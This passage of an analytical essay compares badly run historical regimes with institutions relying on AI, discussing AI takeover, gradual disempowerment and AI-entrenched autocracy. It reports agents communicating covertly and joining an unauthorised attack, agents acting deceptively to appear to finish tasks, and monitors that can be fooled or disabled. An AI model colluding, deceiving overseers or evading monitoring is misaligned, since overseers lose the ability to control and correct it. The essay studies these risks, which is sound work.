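| Sheltered, badly run | 0.4% | 89% |
| Sheltered, well run | 0.2% | 94% |

Bad government doubles the risk in both settings, but it cuts the chance of surviving thirty years by 21 percentage points in the exposed state and by only 5 in the sheltered one. Early modern Europe was closer to the exposed case, which may be why able monarchs there did better at keeping and gaining territory. Most recognised states since 1945 have been closer to the sheltered case, so their rulers have had much more to fear from their own soldiers and citizens than from annexation.

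A dysfunctional state's survival among stronger rivals can depend on its diplomacy as well as on luck. The Ottomans kept British support for decades partly because their diplomats made good use of Britain's fear of Russia. A government can be very bad at collecting taxes and feeding its people but quite good at persuading one strong country to protect it from another.

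## Whether more capable AI would take control from human institutions

Dull rulers have often controlled clever subordinates. That is evidence that dull institutions could control clever AI systems only if the conditions that protected those rulers would also protect an institution from its own AI. Most badly run regimes relied on some mix of four conditions: their challengers couldn't coordinate, their subordinates needed their pay and feared punishment, people who hated the government hid their hatred, and foreign rivals were absent or restrained.

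A regime could often survive the loss of one of these protections. Mobutu, for example, stayed in power for several years after his money ran out, because his opponents were still divided. AI could weaken several of these protections at once.

### Coordination

Stalin's police could arrest officers a few at a time because no officer knew who would join him in resisting. Copies of one AI model have less trouble predicting whether the others would join them. When they run as agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, they can also exchange messages much faster than people can. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that one laboratory had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate in July, and that 700 of them joined an unauthorised attack.

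The economist Tyler Cowen doubts that AI systems would coordinate across the world. In Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), he writes that AI systems in China and America seem unlikely to collude much with each other. He adds that almost any individual would be helpless if the rest of society united against him, but this hardly ever happens except to extreme criminals.

The July attack involved agents from a single laboratory, so it is little evidence about whether rival laboratories' systems would cooperate, and it doesn't refute Cowen. But his comparison works best when there are many independent parties. If most of a country's banks, ministries and army units ran on copies of two or three models, a fault in one model could affect a third or a half of them at once, even if rival systems didn't cooperate.

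An institution could buy AI models from several companies and use one company's model to check another's. This resembles the way dictators split their armies into rival forces, and it has a similar drawback, because systems that can't communicate freely can't work together well.

### Pay and punishment

Owners start with much more control over AI systems than rulers ever had over people. A minister who betrays a dictator may lose his salary, house and life. An AI system has none of these to lose, but it needs chips and electricity, which people own, and its owner can switch it off or retrain it.

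That control is worth less once an institution can't function without the system. Suppose a tax office thinks there is a probability *p* that its AI system has begun to act against instructions. Shutting the system down costs *S*, and leaving a disobedient system running costs *L*. The office should shut it down if

*p* > *S*/*L*.

If trained clerks can take over the work, a shutdown might cost $100 million (*S*) against an *L* of $2 billion, and the office would be justified in ordering one once it was more than 5% sure its suspicion was right. If the office dismissed its clerks years ago, a shutdown might cost $1 billion, and the office would wait until it was more than 50% sure.

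Access to money could weaken the owner's control further. A system that controls bank accounts might rent computers elsewhere and pay people to do what it can't, much as the Frankish mayors of the palace could rely on their own estates. Banks and computing companies could refuse to deal with such a system, but only if they knew their customer was an AI.

### Hidden intentions

Fear keeps people quiet in a dictatorship, and their silence protects the ruler because nobody knows how many others would join a revolt. Silence might not protect an institution from AI in the same way. If one copy of a model is disposed to act against its instructions, the other copies probably are too, so each could predict fairly well what the others would do even if they all hid the tendency from their overseers.

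In its June progress report, METR (2026) found that the most advanced models still relied on reasoning in ordinary language for hard tasks, so monitoring that reasoning would probably work. Stalin's police had no comparable way to monitor a general's thoughts. Agents given hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or appear to complete them, but METR knew of none, outside artificial scenarios, that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

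This is fairly reassuring about what current systems try to do, but less reassuring about the safeguards. METR found that real monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but the monitoring systems varied in quality and could be disabled or fooled.

Large numbers of agents make misbehaviour easier to catch if a monitor's mistakes are independent. Suppose a monitor has only a 5% chance of catching each unauthorised action, and copies of a system take 100 of them. The chance that the monitor misses all 100 is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. But if all the copies use the same trick, and the monitor has a 5% chance of recognising it, that chance rises to 95%.

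### Outside rivals

Weak states can last for a long time if no stronger rival is free to attack them. But competition could push an institution to give up control to AI even if no rival attacks it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that companies that insist on strict human oversight will lose business to those that let AI decide, because AI will eventually make better and faster decisions. It argues that governments will face the same pressure from foreign powers.

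Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, replies in *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* that only a few countries and companies lead in AI, and that their leaders have strong reasons to keep control. He thinks they are very likely in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each side gains by cheating once but both do better if they cooperate for years.

Whether cooperation holds depends on how quickly each side notices cheating. Suppose two governments each get 3 a year while both keep humans in charge. One that secretly hands its decisions to AI gets 4 a year until the other notices and does the same, after which each gets 1. If noticing takes *n* years, cooperation pays as long as

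δⁿ ≥ (4 − 3)/(4 − 1) = 1/3,

where δ measures patience, as before. If the other side notices after one year, δ has to be only about 0.33. If noticing takes three years, δ has to be at least 0.69. Inspectors can count missile silos, but an outsider can't easily tell how many of a government's decisions its officials still make themselves. Davidson's hope is therefore reasonable if the rivals can inspect each other, and much weaker if they can't.

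### Losing control without a takeover

Kulveit and colleagues are mainly concerned that people could lose control of institutions without any AI system trying to seize power. They argue that governments and markets serve people both because people deliberately influence them, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because governments and companies need people's labour, taxes and obedience. Workers' pay makes up about 60% of American GDP, and consumer spending about 70%. If AI does most of the work, institutions will have less reason to keep people educated, healthy or content.

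The paper compares this with rentier states, which rely on revenue from oil or similar sources and depend less on their citizens. Suppose a government collects 100 a year, of which 80 comes from taxing people's work. A general strike that halves their output costs it 40, so it has a financial reason to make a concession worth 20 to end the strike. After automation, it collects 500 a year, of which only 10 comes from taxing people's work. The same strike now costs it 5, so the concession would cost more than the strike.

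Governments depend on people to enforce their orders. Soldiers and police officers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and Egypt's generals let Mubarak fall. A government with automated police and surveillance would have much less to fear from such refusals. Elections might continue, but politicians would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to write them.

Some remedies would only move the problem. If the state taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, people would rely on the state for their living, but it would no longer depend on them. Kulveit and colleagues believe that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process, and that getting each AI system to follow its designers' intentions would not be enough. *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), presented at a leading machine-learning conference, makes the same case. It is a position paper, which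 argues for a view, so its acceptance isn't evidence that the process has begun.

An AI system could gain control without formal authority. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) describes a system that can only talk, but that comes to act through its user as the user stops second-guessing it. Testers might find before release that no single answer can do much harm, but the user may later trust the system far more than they assumed. The paper concludes that the dangerous capability is persistence, not intelligence. The mayors of the palace gained power in a similar way, by running the king's household year after year, although they also had soldiers.

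Accepting advice doesn't always mean losing control, however. A finance minister who accepts a correct forecast, for example, still controls the decision. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models in practice, treats deference as harmless in itself but a problem if, for instance, it distorts people's view of reality or leads them to value judgements that aren't really their own. The study also predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone, so in the early stages some people would probably gain influence at the expense of others.

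### What the critics dispute

In an interview on Robert Wiblin's podcast, David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, compares the process to the decline of English kings and aristocrats. Kings once had absolute power and ended up as figureheads. Aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections, but mostly missed out on the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution.

The kings are a poor example, because they lost much of their power in open conflict, which looks more like a takeover. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I in 1649, and James II fled in 1688 after an invasion that many of his own officers joined. The aristocrats are a better example, since industrialists overtook them without seizing their estates. But the House of Lords could still block most laws until 1911, so this kind of decline can take more than a century. That leaves plenty of time to notice it,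 though AI might change an economy much faster than steam did.

Davidson accepts that most people could lose influence, but he thinks a few would keep it because somebody will own the AI systems and receive the income from their work. He argues that if AI systems somehow earned their own wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50%. He guesses that a future in which all humans lose power, even though AI does what people want, is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

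But ownership can become nominal. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, though he has no say in how the government spends them. Davidson's reply to this kind of worry is that truthful AI advisers would warn owners. In his own attempt at the best case for the paper, however, he describes how that might fail. People come to prefer AI that flatters them and plays down the danger, companies sell it to them, and the few who still insist on honest advice control a shrinking share of the economy.

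Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that these scenarios include little human resistance. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. The workers whom AI displaces are often highly skilled, and may be better at organising than these earlier workers. Jedlička also expects the United States, China and the European Union to adopt AI at different speeds, so a worldwide loss of control seems less likely to him than Kulveit and colleagues suggest.

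Resistance would probably be much greater than the paper allows, but it could still fail. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the machine-breakers and hanged some of them. Workers have the most leverage while employers and governments still need them, so in the tax example they would need to act long before their share of revenue falls from 80% to 2%.

Cowen asks when humans were ever in control. That is a fair question about culture and world markets, which nobody steers, but it is a weaker objection to the worry about governments, because citizens have often been able to remove bad ones. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and will never again have a realistic way to restore it. A country that depends on AI to run its tax system but could still vote to replace the AI has not reached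 that point, which is the outcome Kulveit and colleagues fear.

### Whether dysfunction makes it worse

A badly run institution may be slow to hand its work to AI. Customs officers who depend on bribes have good reason to oppose software that charges everyone the published rate, and ministers who keep out able newcomers may also keep out capable AI. But the same institution will be worse at checking what its AI systems do, because it has fewer experts, poorer records, and staff who don't report bad news.

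Suppose a well-run government lets AI make 60% of its decisions, and its staff could take back 95% of those. It has lost control of 3% of its decisions (0.6 × 0.05). A badly run government lets AI make only 20% of its decisions but could take back just 30% of those, so it has lost control of 14% (0.2 × 0.7). If a budget crisis or a foreign rival then pushes it to delegate 60% as well, that figure rises to 42%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why low adoption is a poor guide to an institution's safety.

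Some writers recommend slowness as a safeguard. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that officials who stop making difficult decisions eventually lose the ability to make them. Sahoo would reserve some important decisions for human deliberation and protect the budgets of bodies that plan for the long term, even though both measures waste money. In his simulations, human capacity falls past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years with standard safeguards. These estimates deserve little weight because they come from assumptions in a short workshop paper, not from measurements of any institution.

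Sahoo's idea also shows why ordinary inefficiency does little to protect institutions from losing control to AI. Requiring judges to write their own decisions slows a court but maintains their skills. A ten-year backlog makes a court just as slow without teaching its judges anything, and it gives the government a strong reason to replace them with software. Dysfunctional institutions that face little competition will therefore probably delegate to AI later than others, and lose more control when they do.

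### What history can support

An advanced AI system would differ from its owners more than any minister or general differed from his ruler. Even the most capable ministers and generals slept, grew old and thought at roughly the same speed as their rulers, and none could make a thousand copies of himself. Some of the differences favour the owners, who could read an AI system's reasoning or restore it to an earlier state, which no ruler could do with a general.

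History is good evidence against the claim that the more able always take control, because a single clear counterexample, such as Stalin's geneticists, refutes it. It is much weaker evidence that institutions will keep control of AI, because it contains only human subordinates. We can't infer from it whether a much larger gap in ability would let an AI system get around the obstacles that stopped them.

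For the people who took power from their rulers, having weapons and acting together mattered more than being abler than those rulers. AI systems that communicate freely and control payments, power grids or weapons would be in a similar position, even if they were no smarter than the officials they worked for. The access an institution gives its AI systems may therefore be a better warning sign than their scores on ability tests. A tax office or power company can measure part of this risk by turning off its AI systems for a day and seeing how much of the work its staff can still do.

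## Whether incompetent rulers could last longer with advanced AI

An AI system that reliably obeyed an incompetent ruler could help him keep power. Mobutu and the Kims stayed in power for decades despite governing terribly, because nobody managed to remove them. Most regimes of this kind have fallen because elites or soldiers changed sides, a succession was disputed, the population revolted, the treasury ran out of money or a foreign army intervened. If AI weakened several of these threats at once, incompetent rulers could last much longer.

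The threats to dictatorships have changed over time. *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) reports that coups ended about a third of the 198 dictatorships that fell between 1946 and 2000, and protests ended 16%. Of those that fell from 2001 to 2017, coups ended 9% and protests 23%.

These shares allow a rough estimate of how much AI could help a ruler stay in power. At a breakdown rate of 5.4% a year, an ordinary autocracy has a 19% chance of lasting thirty years. The table shows how much that chance would rise if AI eliminated some threats and left the others unchanged.

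| Threat eliminated | With the threats of 1946–2000 | With the threats of 2001–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 19% |
| Coups | 33% | 22% |
| Protests | 25% | 28% |
| Both | 44% | 33% |

Even without coups or protests, an ordinary autocracy would be less durable than the revolutionary regimes, 71% of which lasted thirty years. But the table may understate how much longer autocracies would last without those threats. After 2000, elections ended about as many dictatorships as protests did, and many of those elections followed mass protests.

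### Officers, officials and heirs

A dictator needs many people to guard him, watch his opponents and run his ministries. East Germany had about one spy for every 66 citizens, according to research that Frantz and colleagues cite. Rose Hadshar, who studies AI and power at the research organisation Forethought, said in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi that needing other people limits how extreme a ruler's projects can be. She expects AI to remove that limit.

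An automated army wouldn't loot the capital over unpaid wages, as Mobutu's soldiers did, or stand aside during an uprising, as Egypt's generals did. 80,000 Hours warns that developers might train military AI to obey a head of state instead of the law. AI could also help a ruler watch the officials he still needed. China's censors often leave complaints about local corruption online, letting the leadership see which officials are performing badly.

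Insiders are a greater danger to individual rulers than the figures on regimes suggest. Yoo and Moon (2025) note in *Digital Repression Beyond the Masses* that regime insiders oust most authoritarian leaders. Many of these leaders lose office while their regime survives, so a tool that stopped insider plots might prolong a ruler's time in office far more than it prolonged the regime.

But the same technology could make a coup easier. An engineer could build a secret loyalty into the army's software, or a foreign government could hack it. A careless ruler might never check how many people can change the army's orders. Suppose that 20 engineers could each give a plotter control of the army, and each has a 1% chance of doing so in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%. If changing the orders took three engineers, the risk would fall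 to about 0.1%, though it would be higher if the engineers could talk to each other.

AI might also help rulers manage succession. A ruler who names an heir creates a rival, but he could instruct an automated army to obey the heir only after the ruler's death. The heir would have less reason to fear waiting for power, provided he trusted the ruler not to secretly choose a different heir.

Keeping a ruler alive might extend his rule by less than one would expect. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis in which Anders Sandberg found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. They also cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. Both could be right, because most dictators lose power before they die of old age, and the few who die in office often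 leave successors with different ideas.

### Crowds

AI makes it much cheaper to watch a whole population. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes how surveillance supplies data for predictive policing, in which authorities act against people who have not yet done anything.

Kuran's thresholds explain why this could be so effective. In the town where all ten people ended up protesting, the police could have stopped the revolt at one protester by arresting only the person who needed to see one protester before joining. Ordinary police can't identify that person, but a system that read everyone's messages might. The other townspeople would never learn how close they had come to a revolt.

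It would also flag many innocent people. In a country of 10 million with 1,000 plotters, a system that detects 90% of the plotters and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would list 900 plotters and about 100,000 innocent people. Fewer than 1% of the people on the list would be plotters. A capable police force would use the list as a starting point for investigation, but an incompetent one might arrest everyone on it. Frantz and colleagues cite research suggesting that indiscriminate repression can strengthen the opposition.

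Automation would protect rulers from strikes only where it had replaced workers. A poor dictatorship whose mines still relied on human labour would remain vulnerable to strikes by its miners.

### Empty treasuries and foreign armies

Income from AI could replace the copper money and foreign aid that a ruler like Mobutu eventually lost, but it would go mainly to countries with AI companies and data centres. A badly run state that had to rent its AI from abroad would have a new expense and probably little new revenue.

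AI seems least likely to protect a bad ruler from conquest, because his enemies would have it as well. Automating Zaire's army would have helped Mobutu against Rwanda only if Rwanda had not automated its own. Foreign rivals can also undermine a regime without invading. Finnveden and colleagues report Caplan's argument that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people elsewhere were obviously richer and happier.

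Hadshar suggests two ways this pressure might end. One power could become so dominant that it had no rivals. Or several powers could divide the world's resources and have AI systems enforce the bargain forever, though she says it isn't clear that this will be technically possible. An agreement that no later government could break would protect a bad regime far more securely than Britain protected the Ottomans, since Britain did so only while it suited British interests.

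### How a ruler's wishes could outlast him

The lock-in argument concerns much longer periods. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, an institution would need an annual breakdown rate of

1 − 0.5^(1/1,000,000),

or about 0.00007%. This is some 16,000 times lower than the rate for revolutionary regimes. Finnveden and colleagues think AI could make such stability feasible, and they build the argument in steps.

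A ruler would first record what he wants in far more detail than a constitution or book can hold. An AI system could question him about thousands of cases and later judge new ones as he would have. Keeping several copies would protect the record from damage. If each copy has a 1% chance of corruption and the institution follows the majority, it would get the wrong answer about 0.03% of the time with three copies and about 0.001% with five.

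The institution would then need subordinates who carried out these goals faithfully. Human officials also want status, safety and money. Developers could test an AI system in many simulated emergencies. They could also regularly restore it to a state they had already checked, which no ruler could do with a general. If the system met a situation nobody had foreseen, the institution could start an unused copy of the original and ask for its judgement.

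Such an AI system wouldn't age, and copies in many places would protect it from accidents and attacks. If it also had more economic and military power than everyone else, it could watch all possible challengers and stop them from arming. Finnveden and colleagues consider the arguments that AI could store goals and resist attack solid. They are less certain that anyone can build AI with exactly the intended goals, or prevent those goals from drifting as the system learns.

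The argument doesn't depend on the institution governing well. Finnveden and colleagues are most confident about institutions lasting millions of years on Earth, because these could tolerate complete stagnation. Stagnation normally leaves a state weaker than its neighbours, as it did Poland, but a state without neighbours could stagnate safely.

Setting up such an institution would be the hard part. The claim that it could last for millions of years assumes that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to establish it. A ruler like Mobutu could not arrange that, though an incompetent man who inherited control of a superpower might come closer. He also wouldn't need to plan for a million years, because, as Finnveden and colleagues point out, a dominant government could at first invest in staying stable for a few decades and extend the period later.

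The argument also depends on AI staying loyal. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 paper by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, argues that a person who seized power with AI would make it very easy for misaligned systems to take power, because he would have to trust them and couldn't easily use people to control them. 80,000 Hours thinks fear of this could deter some people from trying to seize power. It would probably deter cautious people more than reckless ones, so those who went ahead might be the least able to control the AI they had built.

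### What an incompetent ruler would still get wrong

Better technology doesn't help a ruler who refuses to hear bad news. An AI system fed the exaggerated harvest reports of the Great Leap Forward would have recommended the same seizures of grain. Satellite pictures of the fields might have exposed the exaggeration, but when Peng Dehuai, the defense minister, wrote to Mao about the Leap's problems, Mao dismissed him. A ruler who punishes honest ministers can also order engineers to retrain an accurate AI system until its reports match his views.

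AI might do better at revealing what the public thinks. Frantz and colleagues expect data analysis to help dictators find discontent before it spreads. But people who know that software reads their messages will learn to write harmless ones, so the ruler will learn most about people who don't yet know they are being watched.

An incompetent government could also struggle to keep the systems running. Cuba's power grid collapsed nine times in 2026, which would make it hard to run a data centre there. But rulers can buy a lot of technology without understanding it. The Chinese telecommunications company Huawei has supplied surveillance systems to more than a dozen authoritarian regimes, and Israeli companies have reportedly sold spying software to governments including Angola, Kazakhstan and Nicaragua. Some methods need hardly any skill. Eritrea and Tajikistan repress people online more than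 their technical capacity would suggest, because almost any government can shut down the internet.

A ruler who buys his security abroad depends on the seller. Mobutu needed foreign troops to hold his mining province in the 1970s, and a later ruler might need a foreign company to update the AI software guarding his palace. The company or its government could threaten to cut him off. Or they might decide, as Catherine II did in Poland, that a weak, dependent government served their interests.

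AI advice could also make these rulers better at governing. An AI adviser could teach a minister how to keep a power station running, much as consultants taught the owners of Indian textile mills to manage them better. It would help less with a president who profits from a corrupt customs office, because his failures don't come from ignorance, and he would probably use it to identify disloyal officials instead.

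In China, better government and tighter control can go together. Frantz and colleagues describe "smart city" systems that connect government agencies, which helps the party solve problems and provide services more efficiently. The same connections let the party withhold benefits, such as renting a flat without a deposit, from its critics. A government like this might last longer partly because it had become more competent, so its survival wouldn't be a case of incompetent rule.

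80,000 Hours raises the related possibility that rulers who felt certain of staying in power would have less reason to censor or torture people. It doesn't find the argument compelling, since spite and fanaticism would remain as motives. Rulers who felt secure would also have less reason to correct their mistakes. Stalin's government, for example, learned to fight well partly because the German army was approaching Moscow.

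### What surveillance has done so far

The most careful evidence on AI comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compared local unrest with police purchases of facial-recognition software. Its data covered 9,267 episodes of unrest from 2014 to 2020 and nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China’s authoritarian regime stay in control*.

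When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, police purchases there rose by about 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. To check whether unrest caused the purchases, Beraja and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the unrest predicted by local weather and by whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. The estimated effect was then 0.35 to 0.38. However, this method divides the data at random, and the median estimate from a hundred divisions was only 0.24, which is probably the better guide.

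The police could have bought software that didn't work, so Beraja and colleagues checked how much unrest followed weather that tends to bring people out to protest. There was less unrest in prefectures where the police had already bought more AI. AI bought by other parts of the government made no such difference. Police forces with more of the software later hired fewer officers, which fits the idea that AI lets a ruler depend on fewer people. The software's suppliers also benefited, producing 48.6% more software products two years after their first politically motivated contract.

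This is good evidence that facial recognition can dampen local protest. It is much weaker evidence about how long regimes last, because the Communist Party didn't come close to falling in those years. Beraja and colleagues say they don't attribute China's stability mainly to AI. The Chinese police are unusually well organised, and a weaker force might get much less from the same cameras. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* points out that control in China still relies on neighbourhood committees, local officials and community police stations. Protests over land seizures and unpaid wages continue, and a movement against pandemic lockdowns broke out in 2022.

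Frantz and colleagues studied dictatorships around the world from 2001 to 2017. They combined six expert ratings of how far each government censored, monitored or shut down the internet and social media, and compared each dictatorship with itself in different years. Protest was less likely after a year of heavier digital repression. In Cambodia, the government temporarily blocked Facebook and set up a "Cyber War Team" after protests over the 2013 election. Protests peaked at 36 in 2014 and fell to one in 2017. But Cambodia's government also used brute force, and dictatorships tended to combine digital repression with more torture and imprisonment.

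Regimes that used more digital repression also tended to last longer, but the link was small and not statistically significant. This is weak evidence in either direction because only about thirty of the regimes in the data ended between 2001 and 2017, roughly half of the 65 endings needed to reliably detect a doubling in a regime's risk of ending.

According to Democracy Digest, the same three researchers also wrote in Foreign Affairs that the typical duration of authoritarian rule had more than doubled since 2000, to nearly 25 years. Coups became rarer over the same period, for reasons that may have little to do with technology, so we can't infer from the increase how much digital tools contributed.

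Surveillance does not always prevent revolts. Tunisia's old regime had the third-highest average score for digital repression among the dictatorships that Frantz and colleagues rated, behind only North Korea and Turkmenistan, but protesters overthrew it in 2011. Even before the Arab Spring, governments in the Middle East and North Africa had added internet monitoring and interception centres to their networks of informers, according to EFF, an American digital-rights group. Those tools were much cruder than today's. But Iran, which has newer technology and also scores high on the same measure, still had to kill thousands of people to stop nationwide protests in January 2026.

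### What would strengthen or weaken the worry

Survival data alone will answer the question too slowly. At the rate of collapse from 2001 to 2017, another 65 endings would take almost forty years. Hadshar said in December 2025 that she wouldn't be very worried about extreme concentration of power if AI advanced no further, so the record of older tools may also be a poor guide.

An early sign would be a fall in the number of people a ruler needs. There would be more reason to worry if badly run governments cut their police, soldiers and tax collectors year after year without losing control. There would be still more if one of them failed to pay its troops for months and automated forces kept order, or if soldiers refused to fire on a crowd and machines did it instead. Researchers could also check whether governments that buy these systems survive bad harvests and falls in export prices more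 often than similar governments that don't.

Several coups or revolts against heavily automated governments would be strong evidence against the idea that AI helps incompetent rulers last longer, especially if the plotters had used the ruler's own systems. So would cases where suppliers cut off a ruler in a crisis, or where officials learned to feed the software false reports as easily as they once misled their superiors. If nearly all the countries that gained most from AI surveillance were already well run, the technology would be making capable autocracies safer while doing little for incompetent ones.
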